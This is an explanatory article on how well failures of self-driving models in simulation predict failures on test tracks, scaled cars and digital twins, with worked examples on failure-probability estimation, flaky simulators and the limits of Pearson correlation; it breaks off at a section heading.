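# Do failures found in simulation predict failures of self-driving models? Correlation, significance tests and precision-recall curves

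## What it means for a simulated failure to predict a real one

In simulation-based testing, developers run a self-driving vehicle's software in a virtual world to find situations in which it would fail on a road. The software here is a *driving model*, a learned system (usually a neural network) that turns camera images and other sensor input into steering commands or a planned path. Developers put the model through many *scenes*, such as a sharp left-hand bend or a pedestrian who hesitates halfway across a junction, and note where it crashes or leaves its lane. They want to know whether the physical car would fail in the same scenes.

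Researchers use *paired tests* to study whether simulated failures predict real ones. They run the same driving model through the same scene twice, once in the simulator and once on a platform they trust more, and compare the outcomes. Published comparisons often summarize many paired tests in a single number, which readers can easily overinterpret if they don't know what went into it.

### Testing in a closed loop

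The easy way to test a driving model is to feed it recorded images one at a time and measure how far its steering departs from a human driver's. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, call this model-level testing and consider it a poor guide to failures. Each steering decision changes the car's position, which changes the next image and so the next decision. A small error can disappear, or it can grow until the car leaves the road.

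A *closed-loop* test includes that feedback. The simulator renders what the car's sensors would pick up at its current position, the driving model outputs a steering command or a path, and the simulator moves the car and renders the next view. This repeats many times a second until the car finishes the route or breaks a rule. A drive on a test track is also a closed loop, with real sensors and a real road instead of the rendering.

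In some simulators, the car moves freely while the traffic around it repeats a recording. Waymo, the robotaxi company, compares this to stepping into a video whose traffic doesn't react to you, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Replaying traffic can greatly change failure counts. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models in 656 pairs of simulated episodes. One episode in each pair used replayed traffic, and the other used vehicles that brake for the car. Episodes with a collision that was not the driving model's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with responsive traffic. In almost all of those 195, a replayed vehicle ran into the back of the car, which was no longer driving as it had in the recording. Episodes with an at-fault collision rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be chance. Li and colleagues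 did not test whether their responsive traffic matches real driving, so nobody knows how many of the remaining collisions would happen on a real street.

Every test needs a rule for deciding whether a drive passes or fails. These rules vary a good deal, and some consider who was at fault. Li and colleagues count a collision as the driving model's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Stocco and colleagues, who worked with a small model car on an empty track, counted a failure when the car strayed more than half the track's width from the centre line. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the openpilot driving software to closed-loop driving. Its benchmark gives zero for an at-fault collision, leaving the road, or straying four metres or more outside the route corridor, and otherwise gives credit for progress.

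Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, drove a full-size Lincoln past a pedestrian dummy and required the distance between their centres to stay above 2.5 metres. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre but its side is only 0.95, so a pedestrian beside the door can break the rule while well clear of the car. One track run failed with a closest approach of 2.44 metres. Any rule of this kind turns a continuous quantity into a pass or a fail, so a simulator that is off by ten centimetres can predict the wrong result.

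### Why developers rely on simulation

Developers test self-driving models in simulation mostly because serious crashes are rare. Showing that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of test driving, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies. A software update can require new evidence, and road testing exposes other people to the failures it is supposed to find. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles on roads and billions in simulation.

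Test tracks are safer but slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and half a day to set up their junction, and another half day to do around 25 runs. In simulation they generated 1,294 versions of the same encounter, and about 2% broke the distance rule. If the physical car failed at the same rate, a team picking track runs at random would expect one failure every two days.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles allow simulation as evidence alongside track and road tests, but not as the only basis for approval. A global regulation that a United Nations forum approved in June 2026 requires virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation is still formally a draft. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless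 more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

### The reality gap, and what counts as reality

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real-world run. Part of it comes from the sensors, since rendered images lack the noise, glare and clutter of real ones. Part comes from how the car physically responds to commands. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent identical steering commands to a small physical car and its simulated copy, and in left turns the simulated car's turning radius was 45% smaller than the physical car's. A driving model that keeps one of these cars on the road through a bend may well steer the other off it.

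To measure the gap, a study needs a *reference platform*, which supplies the outcomes the study treats as true. In this literature, "true" means only that the outcome came from the reference platform, and these platforms differ greatly in how close they are to a car on a public road.

The Lincoln on its test track is about as close to real driving as the published comparisons get. Most physical studies use scaled cars, because full-size testing is costly, hazardous and out of reach for most university groups. Stocco and colleagues used a 1:16 scale car. Such a car has real motors and a real camera, but predicting its failures does not show that the same method would work for a two-tonne vehicle in traffic. Its outcomes can also be measured indirectly. Stocco and colleagues' car had no instrument to record its position on the track, so they estimated the position from its camera images with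 a neural network they had trained on restyled simulator images.

Recorded sensor data can be used to check whether a simulated failure of a car's perception software also occurs on real data. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) take a situation in which the software failed in simulation, search a labelled dataset for matching real moments, and propose running the software on those. This can show that the synthetic images caused the failure. It involves no driving, so it doesn't show what the car would have done next.

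In other studies the reference platform is itself a simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a *digital twin*, which copies one particular vehicle, from a *general-purpose simulator*, which does not. It uses two general-purpose simulators to predict the "true failure probability", meaning the probability of failure in a digital twin of a 1:16 scale car. Applying the result to a road vehicle would still require showing that it carries over from the twin to the small car, and from the small car to a full-size one. In *SimFusion* (2026), the reference is a more faithful simulator than the one under test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats no simulator as the reference and counts a failure as "valid" if it occurs in all three simulators used. This filters out the quirks of individual simulators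 but not flaws common to all three, such as lane markings that are cleaner than any real road's.

### Four outcomes of a paired test

A paired test gives a pass or a fail on each platform, so it has four possible outcomes. The numbers in brackets are from the track experiment by Fremont and colleagues.

| | Fails on the reference platform | Passes on the reference platform |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | Shared failure (5) | False alarm (3) |
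| Passes in simulation | Missed failure (1) | Shared pass (14) |

The table covers 23 track runs of seven test cases, two that had failed in simulation and five that had passed. The researchers picked the seven deliberately, so the table doesn't measure how often the car fails at that junction. Both test cases that failed in simulation passed at least once on the track. A single drive is therefore weak evidence for putting a scene in any of the four cells, so researchers repeat each scene when they can and estimate a *failure probability*.

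A false alarm wastes engineering time. Developers chase a defect that exists only in the simulator, and they could make the driving model worse on real roads by training it to cope with the artefact. An automated search that follows spurious failures also wastes test runs on the wrong region. *SimFusion* treats missed failures as the more critical error, with good reason, because they give the developer evidence of safety in a scene where the car is unsafe, and the developer may learn otherwise from a crash. Paired tests cannot catch missed failures in situations that nobody thought to build, and Waymo warns that simulations may smooth over novel situations.

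A scaled-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that a simulator can be too harsh in one setting and too lenient in another, so a fixed correction may not make its failures match real ones. They tested a driving model that steers directly from camera images. On a track with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the model failed all five simulated runs and none of the five physical ones. In a second room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a busier background, the same model passed all three simulated runs and failed all three physical ones. The samples are tiny, but the results are consistent within each room. Scaling down the simulated failure rate would help in the first room but not in the second, where the simulator produced no failures.

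### Three different claims

The claim that a simulator predicts failures could mean that the driving model fails at the same overall rate in simulation as in reality, that it fails in the same scenes, or that the simulator correctly ranks scenes from safest to most dangerous. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 100 scenes, the driving model fails in ten scenes on the reference platform and in ten in simulation, but only one scene produces a failure in both.

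| | Fails on the reference platform | Passes on the reference platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Passes in simulation | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The simulator gets the overall failure rate exactly right, at 10%, but it is no better than chance at predicting which scenes the car will fail in. Ten scenes drawn at random would also be expected to include one real failure. The rates match because there are as many false alarms as missed failures, nine of each, and they will match whenever those two counts are equal, however large they are. Counting agreements does not help much either. The platforms give the same verdict in 82 scenes, but a simulator in which the car never failed would agree with the real results in 90.

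A simulator can also rank scenes correctly but get the overall failure rate wrong. Suppose three scenes have failure probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20% on the reference platform, and 10%, 40% and 90% in simulation. The order is the same, so a team with one day at the track would know which scene to test. But the average failure probability in simulation is more than five times too high, so it would be a bad estimate for the car.

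Published comparisons commonly use three statistics. Pearson correlation measures how closely the failure probabilities in simulation and on the reference platform follow a straight line across scenes. A significance test on that correlation checks whether one at least as strong would be surprising if the two platforms' results were unrelated. A precision-recall curve shows, for each threshold for predicting a failure, what fraction of the scenes predicted to fail really do and what fraction of the real failures are predicted. None of the three measures whether the simulator gets the overall failure rate right. If every failure probability in a simulator were exactly double the correct value, the correlation, the p-value and the curve would be the same as if every probability were correct.

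## How a failure probability is estimated for each scene

A failure probability is the number of failed runs divided by the total number of runs. The hard part is deciding which runs to group together. Biagiola and colleagues describe a complete procedure for lane-keeping, the task of holding a car in its lane. Their procedure is a good example because it illustrates most of the problems with such estimates.

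### Simulators and driving models

The study uses two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, called digital siblings. BeamNG represents a car as a web of weights and springs that can deform, while Udacity treats it as a rigid body. The researchers wanted this difference, hoping each simulator would make up for the other's weaknesses. The reference platform, called the digital twin, is the simulator that comes with Donkey Car, an open-source kit for building small self-driving cars.

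The six driving models are neural networks that turn a single camera image into a steering angle. A fixed formula controls the throttle, so the car slows down in bends. The models use three network designs, Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, with between 100,000 and 26 million parameters. Each design was trained twice, once on plain simulator images and once on images that another network had restyled to look like photographs of a real track.

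The roughly 70,000 training images came from drives by a conventional controller that knew the exact shape of the road. All six driving models were trained on equal shares of data from the three simulators, including the digital twin, so none was tested in an unfamiliar simulator. A model that hadn't been trained on BeamNG's graphics might fail more often there, and its results might match the reference platform less closely.

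### From control points to a grid of scenes

Each test is a road, which the program stores as a short list of control points on a flat plane. It draws a smooth curve through all of them except the first and last, so a road with nine control points passes through seven. Any simulator can rebuild the road from this list. The program rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square. The car starts in the middle of the right-hand lane, drives at up to 30 km/h, and fails if it leaves the lane before the end of the road.

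Many random roads are too easy to be informative. In the digital twin, the driving models trained on restyled images completed 92% to 96% of 25 random roads, and those trained on plain images completed 52% to 84%. A search program, DeepHyperion, was therefore used to look for difficult roads. It starts with 20 random roads, then picks one, shifts its control points and has the car drive the new road, repeating this 100 or 150 times depending on the driving model.

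DeepHyperion sorts the roads into a grid by the number of turns and the curvature of the sharpest bend. Each cell holds one road per search. When a new road belongs in an occupied cell, the program keeps whichever road brought the car closer to leaving the lane. Once a cell holds a road on which the car failed, that road stays for the rest of the search.

Five runs of the search in each simulator for each driving model produced 10,260 tests in total. The five grids were then pooled. A scene here means a cell in the pooled grid, such as "three turns, with a maximum curvature of 0.25".

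Because the search never replaces a failing road in a cell with a passing one, the cell's failure probability in the simulator that ran the search is the share of searches that found at least one failure there. This share can be much higher than the chance of failure on a typical road of the same kind. For example, if the car would fail on 10% of the roads that fit a cell and each search tries six of them, about 47% of the searches would end with a failing road in that cell.

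### Rerunning the roads and counting failures

The authors next drove the roads from BeamNG's searches in Udacity, and the roads from Udacity's searches in BeamNG. Each simulator then had a result for every road, and its failure probability for a cell pools the roads from both sources. If the car fails on n₁ of the N₁ roads that BeamNG's searches found, and on n₂ of the N₂ roads brought over from Udacity, BeamNG's failure probability for the cell is

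(n₁ + n₂) / (N₁ + N₂).

If the model fails on four of BeamNG's own five roads and one of five imported roads, the estimated failure probability is 5/10, or 0.5. The imported roads were chosen because they were hard in the other simulator, so they will often lower the estimate.

The method is evaluated by driving the same roads in the digital twin, which gives what the paper calls the true failure probability of each cell. This probability describes the hard roads that the searches kept, so it gives little information about how often the car would fail on ordinary roads.

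### Multiplying two simulators' probabilities

Each cell now has one failure probability from BeamNG and one from Udacity. Multiplying them gives a single prediction for the digital twin. The product is high only if the car often fails in both simulators, and it is zero if the car never fails in one of them.

Multiplying the simulators' failure probabilities can give too low an estimate even when each simulator is perfect. If two simulators were perfect copies of the reference platform, each would give an estimate of 0.5 in a scene with a true failure probability of 0.5, but the combined prediction would be 0.25. A third perfect copy would lower it to 0.125. The table compares the product with two other ways to combine a pair of probabilities.

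| Simulator A | Simulator B | Product | Average | Square root of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the failure probabilities from BeamNG and Udacity gives the chance that two independent drives, one in each simulator, both fail. A developer instead wants to know the chance that a single drive on the reference platform fails, which is usually higher.

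Biagiola and colleagues call the rule conservative, because it reports a failure only where the simulators agree. They argue that this suits teams whose budget for field tests is too small to spend on false alarms. But the rule errs towards underestimating risk, which is the opposite of what "conservative" normally means in safety engineering. *SimFusion*, by contrast, treats missed failures as worse than false alarms. It trains a classifier to predict whether a fast simulator and a more faithful one will give the same result on a scene, and if they might not, it runs the scene in the more faithful one.

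Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose the car fails 10% of the time in both simulators, and each simulator has ten independent runs. Each simulator then has a 35% chance of recording no failures, so there is a 58% chance that at least one records none and the combined prediction for this scene is exactly zero.

The shrinkage caused by multiplying the two estimates matters less to a team that only wants to rank scenes by risk. When both simulators give the same estimate for each scene, the product is that estimate squared, which leaves the order of the scenes unchanged. Taking the square root of the product would always keep the product's ranking, and would give 0.5 when both estimates are 0.5. The result would still be zero whenever either simulator shows no failures.

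The study also measures how far the car strays from the centre of the lane, and for this it takes the smaller of the two simulators' values. This also favours agreement between the simulators, but it leaves two identical values unchanged. The study multiplies the failure figures because they are probabilities, but taking the smaller value would have worked for probabilities too, without shrinking them.

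### How noisy a cell is

Suppose that each run in a cell fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. The score of one run has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N runs has variance

p(1 − p) / N.

The square root of this is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the p it is supposed to measure.

| p | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
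|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

DeepHyperion keeps one road per cell in each search, and there are five searches for each of the two simulators. If the cells are the same in every search, a cell holds at most ten roads, and fewer if some searches never reached it. With ten runs and a failure probability p of 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate is almost as large as p. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take 900 runs in that cell.

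The formula is misleading when a cell shows no failures, because an estimate of zero gives a variance of zero, as if the scene were certainly safe. A car that fails 26% of the time in a scene would still get through ten runs without a failure about 5% of the time.

The digital twin's figures are just as noisy, because they come from the same few roads. In one analysis, the study labels a cell as a failure if the car fails on even one of its roads in the twin. A cell with a 5% failure probability would get that label 23% of the time if it held five roads, and 40% if it held ten. So the label depends partly on how many roads the searches left in the cell. Such noise on either platform also tends to weaken the measured correlation between the two.

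### Different roads in the same cell

The formula assumes that every run in a cell has the same chance of failure. In this study, each run in a cell uses a different road, and the roads share only their number of turns and the curvature of their sharpest bend. That bend might come right after the start on one road and at the end of a long straight on another. Two roads might also turn in opposite directions, which can matter a good deal. In the small-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the simulated car turned much more tightly than the physical one in left turns.

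A failure probability of 0.5 could therefore mean that the car has an even chance of failing on each of ten roads, or that it always fails on five of them and never on the other five. The difference matters because in the second case an engineer can study the five failing roads to find the feature they share, which the grid has missed. One run per road is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

The two cases also differ in how much the estimate would change if someone repeated the experiment. Write pᵢ for the failure probability of road i, p̄ for their average and V for the variance of the pᵢ. If someone drove the same N roads again, once each, the variance of the estimate would be

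[p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / N.

When all the roads are equally risky, V is zero and this formula reduces to the earlier one. When the car always fails on half the roads and never on the rest, V is 0.25 and the variance is zero, so repeating the experiment on the same roads would give exactly 0.5 every time. But if someone drew ten new roads of the same kind at random, the result would vary with the roads drawn, and p̄(1 − p̄)/N would again be the right formula.

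Driving each road several times would separate the two sources of variation. With R roads driven K times each, the variance of the estimated failure rate over new draws of roads is V/R plus the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by RK. Extra repeats shrink only the second term. A team therefore needs more roads to learn about three-turn roads in general, and more repeats only helps it learn about the particular roads it drives.

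A paired comparison avoids part of this problem because both simulators and the digital twin use the same roads. If a cell happens to contain unusually hard roads, its failure probability will tend to be high on every platform. The chance selection of roads therefore distorts a comparison between platforms less than it distorts a claim about a whole class of roads.

### When the same test gives different verdicts

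Repeating a drive is informative only if the result can change. In a repeatable simulator, a driving model with no randomness would drive the same road the same way every time, but several widely used simulators are not repeatable.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran randomly generated tests ten times each. They used five combinations of simulator and driving system, with 1,000 tests for four of them and 100 for the slowest. For each safety requirement, they counted the tests that passed at least once and failed at least once. The table gives the requirement with the most such tests in each combination.

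| Simulator and driving system | Requirement | Tests with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | Distance from other vehicles | 74% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | Staying in lane | 40% |
| CARLA, built-in controller | Distance from fixed objects and pavement | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | Distance from other vehicles | 6% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | Staying in lane | 1% |

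The last row is the closest to the digital siblings study, which also used an empty road and a lane-keeping rule. It suggests that BeamNG's test results in that study may have been fairly stable, although the row is for BeamNG's own driver, not one of the networks that Biagiola and colleagues tested. With traffic, BeamNG was the least stable simulator.

Amini and colleagues also watched videos of 40 tests with varying results. They judged that only one broke the laws of physics, because the streets disappeared and left the car with no ground under it. In others the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in the rest, or stopped at a red light and then failed to move off on green. They argue that testers should investigate such runs instead of throwing them away. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded its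 unstable tests, which were 1% to 5% of the total depending on the definition of a failure. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels for training a classifier, but it would be a mistake when estimating failure probabilities, because it removes the scenes in which the car fails only some of the time.

The driving system itself could cause the variation. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, tried to rule this out by using a driving model with frozen weights and controlled randomness. They ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, and in 40 of them the number of safety violations changed from run to run. Some of those 40 may have failed in every run, with different numbers of violations. Depending on the run, the car at one four-way stop got through safely, hit a red car, got stuck facing it,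 or got stuck and then drove on into several collisions. The researchers suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew into different outcomes.

In another of their scenarios, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, yet CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. The variation came from how collisions were counted, so more repeats would have given a precise estimate of a number that had little to do with how well the car drove.

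Unstable verdicts are a particular problem for a search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, which shares two authors with the digital siblings paper, warns that the digital siblings method could evolve unstable tests because it runs each road in only one simulator during the search. Under DeepHyperion's rule, a road on which the car fails once by chance keeps its cell until the search ends. The newer method runs every candidate road in several simulators during the search and favours roads on which the results agree.

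A repeatable simulator has the opposite drawback, because each exact scenario has a failure probability of either 0 or 1, however many times the tester runs it. Osikowicz and colleagues found no variation in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, which they tested with a different driving model. Fremont and colleagues showed with repeated track runs that physical cars are less consistent. To get a comparable failure probability from a repeatable simulator, the tester has to vary something on purpose, such as the car's starting position.

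### Settings that change which failures count

Li and colleagues varied the start in this way when they compared replayed traffic with traffic that brakes for the car. With each kind of traffic, they ran four driving models three times in each of 55 recorded scenes, which makes 660 episodes. One of the three runs started exactly as in the recording. The other two shifted the car's starting position sideways by up to 30 centimetres, its heading by up to 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) and its speed by up to one metre per second. Four episodes with replayed traffic broke down for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs with the same driving model, scene and starting conditions.

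Responsive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that were not the driving model's fault. The share of episodes with such a collision fell by 28 percentage points. The fall was between 21 and 32 points for each of the four driving models, so it doesn't depend on one unusual model. Since an episode lasts at most 12 seconds, these figures can't be read as rates per kilometre or per hour of ordinary driving.

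The share of episodes with an at-fault collision changed little, rising by 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). After changing the traffic, a team would therefore estimate a far lower failure probability if it counted every collision as a failure, but about the same or a slightly higher one if it counted only at-fault collisions.

The interval was calculated by resampling whole scenes, because runs in the same scene are not independent. Twelve runs on one street, from four driving models and three starting positions, give less information than twelve runs on different streets. Applying p(1 − p)/N to each kind of traffic, as if all 656 episodes were independent, would give an interval from about 0.00 to 0.08, which is too narrow.

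The amount of traffic may matter as well as its behaviour. In a test on 20 of the scenes, Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with three simple vehicles. This changed whether the car collided in 52% of episodes for the driving model UniAD and 45% for the driving model TransFuser. The swap altered both the number of vehicles and their behaviour, so the test doesn't show which was responsible. Switching off the software that cleans up the rendered images changed the outcome in 10% and 15% of episodes respectively, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

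A setting applied after the drives can also change the failure count. The rendered images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so Li and colleagues mark each moment as trusted or untrusted. They attribute an at-fault collision to the driving model only if it happens at a trusted moment. With responsive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions met this condition. That share depends on how far the car's heading may differ from the recorded path before the images stop being trusted. For VAD, the driving model with the most at-fault collisions, about 16 of its 46 collisions happen at trusted moments with a limit of 5 degrees, and about 24 with a limit of 15 degrees.

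## Pearson correlation across scenes

Once every scene has a failure probability from the simulator and another from the reference platform, a researcher can plot each scene as a dot, with the simulated probability on the horizontal axis and the reference probability on the vertical axis. Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. It is 1 if they all lie on an upward-sloping line and −1 if they all lie on a downward-sloping one. If the two probabilities are unrelated, r is close to 0.

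The dots here are scenes, all run with the same driving model, but papers also calculate r across things other than scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports it across six versions of a driving model, so each dot is a version. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024), by Fei, Andersson and Tingberg at Volvo Cars, calculates it across successive moments of a single drive. A high r across versions or moments doesn't imply a high r across scenes.

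### The formula

Write xᵢ for the simulated failure probability of scene i, yᵢ for its true failure probability, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages of each over all scenes. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where Σ means "add up over all scenes".

The numerator adds up one product per scene. The product is positive if both probabilities are above their averages or both are below, and negative if one is above and the other below. Scenes far from the average on both platforms contribute most. In the study by Biagiola and colleagues, one cell of the grid contains roads with a single turn and a maximum curvature of 0.23. The driving model Dave-2, trained on plain images, failed on all of these roads in both general-purpose simulators and on half of them in the digital twin. Most cells had no failures, so both of this cell's probabilities are far above average and it raises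 r, even though the simulators' estimate is twice the digital twin's.

The denominator measures how much the probabilities vary from scene to scene on each platform, and dividing by it keeps r between −1 and 1. If one platform gives every scene the same probability, the denominator is zero and r is undefined. A team therefore can't calculate r if its driving model never fails in simulation, whether because the model is safe or because the simulator is too easy.

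Swapping x and y does not change r, so r does not distinguish a false alarm from a missed failure. It also gives every scene equal weight, regardless of how many runs its estimate is based on or how often a car would encounter that scene on the road.

### A worked example with 100 scenes

In an example with 100 scenes, each scene runs once in simulation and once in reality, and a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0. Five scenes fail in simulation and five fail in reality, including two that fail in both. The average score is 0.05 on each platform, so a failure is 0.95 above average and a pass is 0.05 below.

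| Outcome | Product for one scene | Scenes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 2 | 1.805 |
| False alarm | 0.95 × −0.05 = −0.0475 | 3 | −0.1425 |
| Missed failure | −0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475 | 3 | −0.1425 |
| Shared pass | −0.05 × −0.05 = 0.0025 | 92 | 0.230 |
| Total | | 100 | 1.750 |

On each platform, the squared deviations add up to 5 × 0.9025 + 95 × 0.0025, or 4.75. The denominator of r is the square root of 4.75 × 4.75, which is 4.75, so r is 1.75/4.75, or about 0.37. Repeating the calculation with other numbers of shared failures gives the following values.

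| Shared failures, out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Each extra shared failure adds about 0.21. Fei and colleagues use a common set of labels in which an r of 0.1 to 0.3 is weak, 0.3 to 0.5 low, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything higher high. Going from one shared failure to three takes this simulator from weak to moderate. Rerunning the same 100 scenes could easily change the label. (A p-value addresses a separate question, whether an r this large would be surprising if the platforms were unrelated.)

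Adding scenes without failures does little to stabilize r. With 1,000 scenes but still only five failures on each platform, each shared failure raises r by 0.20. With 50 failures on each platform in the same number of scenes, each raises it by about 0.02. When failures are rare, the number of failures in a study is therefore a much better guide to the stability of r than the number of scenes.

Uneventful scenes raise r a little. If each platform has five failures and two are shared, r is 0.20 among 20 scenes, 0.37 among 100 and 0.40 among 1,000, levelling off at the fraction of failures that the platforms share. A study could raise its r just by adding straight, empty roads on which no platform fails.

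Pearson's r has a similar weakness with graded probabilities. Suppose the failure probabilities in 99 scenes average 3% on both platforms, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and are uncorrelated between platforms. In the hundredth scene, the car always fails on both. Over all 100 scenes, r is 0.96, and only a scatter plot would show that the simulator gives no information about 99 of them.

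### Association and agreement

Multiplying every simulated probability by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change r. A simulator that reports a tenth of every true failure probability therefore has an r of exactly 1, because the factor of a tenth appears in both the numerator and denominator of the formula and cancels. A developer who trusted its numbers would think that a car that fails in half of all runs fails in one in twenty.

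Two measurements can be perfectly correlated without agreeing. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, give the example of skinfold calipers, which pinch a double layer of fat. The caliper reading and half that reading have a correlation of 1, but the two are not interchangeable. Bland and Altman call r "a totally inappropriate method" for judging agreement.

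Several other measures do respond to errors of scale and offset:

- The *calibration slope* is the slope of the line that best predicts the true probability from the simulated one. It should be 1, and the line should also pass through zero.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result of each run on the reference platform, with a failure scored as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower is better.
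- The *concordance correlation* is 2s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²], where s_xy is the covariance (the top line of r divided by the number of scenes) and s_x² and s_y² are the variances. It equals r if the two platforms have the same average and the same spread, and is closer to zero otherwise.

The table applies these to five scenes with true failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. One imaginary simulator gives a tenth of each probability, and another adds 0.2 to each. A third swaps the first scene's value with the second's and the fourth's with the fifth's, but gives the correct value for the middle scene.

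| Simulator | r | Calibration slope | Brier score | Concordance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true value | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| True value plus 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| Neighbours swapped | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.198 | 0.80 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.190 | 1.00 |

The simulator with the lowest r gives the most accurate probabilities after the perfect simulator. Its probabilities are never off by more than 0.1, while the simulator that reports a tenth of the true probability is off by 0.45 in the most dangerous scene.

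Even a perfect simulator has a Brier score above zero when the car fails only some of the time, because nobody can predict the result of a single run. The score is also hard to interpret when failures are rare. If the car fails in 1% of runs, a simulator in which it never fails scores 0.01, which looks excellent. A simulator's score is more useful when compared with the score from predicting the average failure rate for every scene.

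Pearson's r ignores errors of scale, but these are easy to fix once measured. If the simulated probabilities are always a tenth of the true ones, the team can multiply them by ten. However, estimating the factor takes paired tests, and the same factor has to hold in new scenes. A single factor would not have worked in the scaled-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, where the simulator was too harsh in one room and too lenient in the other.

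Bland and Altman recommend a plot instead of a single number. For each scene, it shows the difference between the two measurements against their average, with horizontal lines at the mean difference and two standard deviations above and below it. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall between the outer lines. They tried it on two meters for how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the two meters' readings had an r of 0.94, but the outer lines were at −80 and +76 litres a minute, which is far too wide for clinical use when most readings were between 350 and 660.

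For failure probabilities, the plot would show a developer how many percentage points the simulator is typically off by. Differences are limited near zero, since two probabilities that average 0.05 can't differ by more than 0.10, while two that average 0.50 can differ by 1. One pair of lines for all scenes would therefore be too wide for the safe scenes and too narrow for the dangerous ones. Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms when differences grow with the average, but many scenes have an estimate of zero, which has no logarithm. Separate plots for safe and dangerous scenes would be more practical.

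Fei and colleagues reported an error measure alongside r because r doesn't show how close two signals are. They drove a car on a test track five times in each of three situations and compared its motion with a simulation. When another vehicle cut in ahead, r for the car's forward acceleration was 0.95 or 0.96, but the typical error was 21% to 23% of the signal's typical size. In one run where the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle, r was 0.99 for speed and 0.98 for sideways acceleration, with errors of 4% and 27%. These are correlations over time, which are more easily high than correlations across scenes because any two cars that brake for the same obstacle will both slow down.

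An error measure can also miss a difference in scale if researchers rescale the results first. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares simulated and physical robot arms under disturbances such as changed lighting or unfamiliar objects. After extra training in the simulator, the correlation between simulated and physical robots' sensitivity to each disturbance rose from r = 0.875 to 0.970, and the mean absolute error fell from 0.110 to 0.041. But the researchers had first rescaled each robot-control model's results so that its least harmful disturbance scored 0 and its most harmful scored 1. A small error on this scale shows that the simulator ranks and spaces the disturbances well, but the simulated robots could still succeed twice as often as the physical ones.

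A simulator's pass/fail results can match another platform's in many scenes without being correlated with them. In the opening section's example, r is more informative than the agreement rate. The platforms had the same result in 82 of 100 scenes but shared no more failures than chance would produce, so r is exactly 0.

### The ceiling on r for pass/fail results

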